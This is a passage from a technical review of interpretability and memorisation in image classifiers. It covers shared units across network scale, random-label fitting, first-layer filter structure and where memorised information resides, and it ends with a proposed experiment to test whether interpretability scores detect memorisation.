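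Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested this on vision transformers with about 80 million to 5 billion weights. They called a pair of units shared if each was the other's closest match. They then showed the model GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. At each network size, they used five sets of 100 shared units and five sets of 100 others. The answer was yes more often for shared units than for the others. As network size increased, the proportion of yes answers rose for shared units and fell for the others.

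As a check on the judge, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new pictures would activate a unit, when five did and five did not. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its judgements became stricter when it was given more pictures, but the gap between shared and other units remained. However, the judgements were based only on strong activations. Also, if shared units are concentrated in certain layers, part of the gap could come from differences between layers.

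The number of shared units grew more slowly than network size, as N^0.5 to N^0.7 for N units. A network with ten times as many units would have about three to five times as many shared ones. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which the most important features have their own units and the rest are mixed in ways that differ between networks. The slower growth may also help explain why average agreement didn't rise with width in Brown and colleagues' ResNets, since a wider network can have more shared units but gain even more unshared ones.

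Untrained networks had very few shared units, although Brown and colleagues found that untrained networks agree more than trained ones. Both results could be right. If many random units respond to brightness, their correlations will be high, but most of them will have the same closest match, which can form a mutual pair with only one of them. DINOv3 was an exception to the growth pattern, as its shared units did not increase steadily with model size. Its features were still among the easier ones to understand in Colin and colleagues' comparison of foundation models, so interpretability can't depend only on shared units.

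The repeated AlexNets would allow a direct test for convolutional networks. One could match their conv5 units across runs, then compare the best-matched and worst-matched units by IoU score or by people's success in the forced-choice task.

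## Comparing interpretability with the fitting of random labels

A network that memorises the label of every training picture doesn't need features that apply to new pictures. If people could name its units as easily as those of a network that generalises, nameable units would not be evidence that a network has learned its task. Researchers can make a memorising network for this comparison by training it on random labels.

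### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or labels drawn at random from the ten classes. They used small versions of AlexNet and Inception (the family that includes GoogLeNet), as well as some fully connected networks. The table gives results for training without random cropping of the images or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

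| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.0% | 100% | 10.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The random labels hardly affected training accuracy, while test accuracy fell to the chance level of 10%. With the same settings as for true labels, training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels.

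The networks could also fit pictures without visual structure. When Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of each picture in a different random order, or replaced the pictures with random noise, training accuracy still reached 100%. Fitting began sooner than for ordinary pictures with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise pictures differ more from each other than two photographs of the same class do.

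Regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay and dropout that discourage overfitting, improved test accuracy but did not usually prevent networks from fitting random labels. When trained on ImageNet's true labels, Inception V3 had a test accuracy of 77.8% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, and still reached 59.8% without them, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With dropout and weight decay, it still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. The exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

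### How few weights memorisation needs

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n images of d values each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which they cropped to 28 × 28 pixels, this comes to 100,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights. Their small Inception network has 16 times as many.

The first d weights turn each picture into a different number. Each hidden unit then subtracts its own threshold, and the thresholds lie between these numbers. Suppose three pictures have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1.

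| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output with weights 2, −6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Third | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 − 9 + 5 = 1 |

Each picture activates one more unit than the previous picture, so we can set the output weights in turn to produce any labels. All the units respond to the same arbitrary direction, so there is nothing in them to interpret. The same construction also fits the true labels, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a network's units are meaningful.

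Traditional theory explains good generalisation by limits on what a type of network can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states that a network with such limits should have a high training error on random labels. The training error was low, so neither limited capacity nor high training accuracy can explain why these networks generalise from true labels.

It doesn't follow that networks trained on true labels merely memorise them. Memorising the training labels isn't enough to classify new pictures, but Inception classified 85.8% of new pictures correctly. Networks also tend to learn general patterns before they memorise. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with half the labels shuffled. Early in training, the networks assigned many mislabelled pictures to their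 true classes, and only later learned the wrong labels.

### Orderly filters without a task

A network trained on random labels can still learn something about its images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) compares first-layer filters with the image patches they process. A 3×3 filter on colour images has 27 weights, one for each colour value in a patch. The covariance matrix of the patches describes how these 27 values vary together, and its eigenvectors are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across patches. In photographs, the strongest pattern is roughly overall brightness, followed by gradual changes from one side of the patch to the other.

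Maennel and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the covariance matrix of the trained filters has the same eigenvectors as that of the patches. They assume that the patches follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the random starting weights favour no direction. Let w_i be the amount of pattern i in a filter. If one reverses pattern i in every patch, the resulting data are exactly as probable as the original data, and random labels fit both equally well. Training on the reversed data, from starting weights reversed in the same way, gives the same filters with the sign of w_i reversed. Since both outcomes are equally probable,

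E[w_i · w_j] = E[−w_i · w_j] = 0

for any two different patterns i and j. The filters' weights are therefore uncorrelated along these patterns, which makes the patterns eigenvectors of the filters' covariance too. The argument works for any learning rate and any number of random classes.

Real patches don't follow a normal distribution, and true labels depend on the picture. But the result should still hold approximately for true labels, because a patch of 3 × 3 pixels contains very little information about whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters stayed close to this alignment throughout training with either true or random labels. Maennel and colleagues pooled the filters of 70 networks to display the alignment, because it is hard to see in individual filters.

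Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how similar the filters are after training on true and random labels. For each patch pattern u_i, they calculated the average squared response of the K filters:

e_i² = (1/K) · Σ (w_k · u_i)²

For a VGG-11, the correlation between the profiles from true-label and random-label training was 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA, a dataset of faces. The correlation between the random-label profiles and those of the untrained filters was at most 0.14. Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest on true labels, which hardly changed the performance of deep networks.

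These orderly filters are therefore neither specific to the task nor necessary for it, and finding them is not evidence that a network has learned to recognise anything. The same caution may apply to colour and texture detectors in early layers. However, rotating the filters doesn't change the profiles, so the profiles don't show whether individual units would get the same labels.

### Faster learning and inactive units

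Maennel and colleagues tested whether anything learned from random labels helps with new pictures. They trained a VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 other pictures with either true or new random labels. In both cases, it learned faster than a network trained from scratch.

This could happen because training enlarges the weights, which changes how strongly later updates affect the network. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled the weights back to their original overall size before fine-tuning, and the advantage remained. In a network with one convolutional layer, they also replaced the pre-trained filters with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance. Almost all of the advantage remained, so it depended little on the particular filters.

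They then skipped random-label training and calculated starting filters from the covariance of each layer's inputs. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with three convolutional layers.

| Layers with calculated filters | After 100 training steps | After 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| All three | 40% | 56% |

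Most of the benefit is speed. In the VGG-16 experiment, final test accuracy on true labels was lower after random-label training than without it.

Random-label training slowed later learning when the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes were different. Many units, especially in later layers, had become so specialised that few new pictures activated them. If no picture activates a ReLU unit, training cannot adjust its incoming weights, so the network has fewer usable units for the new task. Making the layers wider reduced the harm.

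### Different answers from the same random labels

Networks trained on true labels mostly agree in their answers, even though many of their units have no close match. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, asked whether networks that memorise the same random labels also agree on new pictures. They trained three groups of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with true labels, one with random labels, and one with random pixels in place of the pictures. The networks in each group had the same training data and differed only in their starting weights.

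A network's answer is a probability for each of the ten classes. For M networks with answers p_m and average answer p̄, Attri and Guth measured disagreement as

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(p_m)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one network is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog. Each answer has an entropy of 0, but their average is evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit, so D = 1. If both networks are evenly split between cat and dog, D = 0, since they are uncertain but agree.

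With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test pictures. With random labels, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on test pictures they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Random pixels raised test disagreement even further, close to the level of networks choosing classes independently. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) similarly reports that the deep layers of generalising networks are more alike than those of memorising ones.

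This rules out one simple account of memorisation, in which every network gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture and all networks measure similarity the same way. Each network could still copy the label of the most similar training picture using its own measure of similarity. An explanation of how one memorising network classifies new pictures may therefore not apply to another, even if both fit the training labels perfectly.

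Attri and Guth also varied the number of training pictures n from 3,125 to 50,000. Random labels required wider networks as n grew, but each picture needed fewer presentations before a sufficiently wide network had memorised it. The number of passes through the data needed for 95% training accuracy roughly followed

t = a + b/n

where a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, and b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three. With b = 75,000, random labels need about 59 presentations per picture for the smallest set and 36 for the largest.

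Attri and Guth infer that the networks don't memorise each picture independently. Another possibility is that training has a start-up phase of fixed length. Multiplied by n, the formula gives a total of a·n + b presentations, and with 108 pictures per training step, b corresponds to about 700 steps regardless of the size of the dataset. A larger dataset would then need fewer presentations per picture, even if learning one picture didn't help the network learn the others. In other runs, Attri and Guth enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps per pass constant, but they raised the learning rate in proportion, so these runs don't exclude a start-up phase either. They don't commit to a mechanism.

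### Where the memorised information is

Networks trained on true labels also retain information about individual pictures. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured how much. They gave every ImageNet training picture a second label, chosen at random from 100,000 possibilities, and trained a vision transformer on the true labels as usual. At the same time, they trained a single linear layer, the random-label prediction head, to predict the second label from the transformer's activations. The head's errors did not affect the transformer's weights.

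By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. A head trained on the activations of an untrained transformer failed, so the head could not have done this alone. When Becker and colleagues attached a head after each of the 12 blocks, accuracy was almost 0% after the first block and high after the later ones. The early activations still contain a lot of detail about each picture, but apparently not in a form that a linear layer can use to tell the pictures apart.

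Becker and colleagues call this memorisation, but the transformer may represent any two pictures differently, even ones it has never seen. One could check this by training a head on random labels for new pictures. If that head did equally well, its accuracy would measure how well the representation separates pictures in general, rather than what the transformer has stored about the training pictures.

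Becker and colleagues also penalised the transformer when a head on the last block predicted the random labels. Test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, but heads on blocks 2 to 6 became better at predicting the random labels, so the information had moved to earlier blocks. Penalising all 12 blocks suppressed the information throughout but did not improve test accuracy. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a penalty on the final representation lowered test accuracy. They suggest that details of individual pictures are useful when a dataset has too few examples of each kind. The penalty helped the transformer only when they trained it on a large share of ImageNet, which supports this explanation.

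The depth profile comes from a transformer, and the evidence on convolutional networks is mixed. Stephenson and colleagues found that memorisation in a VGG-16 occurred mostly in the later layers. Restoring those layers to their weights from earlier in training recovered much of the lost ability to generalise. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found that restoring the final layers of ResNets had little effect on their answers for mislabelled pictures they had memorised. Removing a few units, often about five, could change the answer for such a picture, and these units were scattered over several layers. Maini and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the pictures, compared with half in the VGG-16 experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

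If a few scattered units do most of the memorising, an average interpretability score for a layer could easily miss them.

### Whether interpretability scores detect memorisation

A limited search found no study that counts concept detectors in networks trained entirely on random labels or tests whether people understand those networks' units. Zhou and colleagues do not list random labels among their training conditions.

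The closest result is from Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*. They studied 60 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. For each network, they approximated a layer's activations on 50 pictures of one class as sums of a few non-negative directions, as CRAFT does, and measured how many directions the network needed to keep its accuracy. In later layers, networks trained with more random labels generally needed more directions. This measure distinguished the networks better than removing random units, the test in which Morcos and colleagues had found memorising networks more fragile.

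This suggests that networks that generalise represent the pictures of a class with fewer shared features. However, if "class" here means the label used in training, random labels make the pictures in a class more varied, which could itself increase the number of directions. Collins and colleagues also didn't test whether people could understand the directions.

Networks trained on random labels can still contain information about the true classes. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on fully random labels, then used the true labels to fit a simple classifier to the activations of one layer. The classifier's test accuracy was 69% for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes (chance is 10%), but only 4% for an AlexNet on CIFAR-100 (chance is 1%). Some of this information may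 not come from training, since Zhang and colleagues reached 83% on CIFAR-10 with a classifier on top of random filters.

There are reasons to expect either result for concept detectors. Zhou and colleagues found that units tend to represent the concepts a network needs for its training task, and random labels don't require any particular concept. But a network may find it easier to tell a million pictures apart if some of its units respond to objects. The following experiment would help to settle the question:

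1. Train several copies of Inception V3 on ImageNet with true labels and several with random labels, and keep several untrained copies as a baseline. Use the same architecture and regularisation throughout, and stop when the two trained groups fit about the same share of their labels.
2. Run Network Dissection on every layer, and count the distinct concepts with a detector, as Bau and colleagues do. Repeat the count after a random rotation, and record how many units are inactive.
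3. Give people the forced-choice task for randomly chosen units from each group, with a separate baseline for success by elimination. Use only pictures from outside the training set, since a memorising unit might respond strongly to a few training pictures that have nothing in common.

If the random-label networks had about as many object detectors in their later layers as the true-label networks, and people understood their units equally well, neither score would be evidence that a network generalises. If the random-label networks scored no better than the untrained copies, both scores would distinguish training on true labels from training on entirely random ones. Networks trained with 10%, 20% and 50% random labels would then show whether the scores also detect the smaller amounts of memorisation that are likely in practice.
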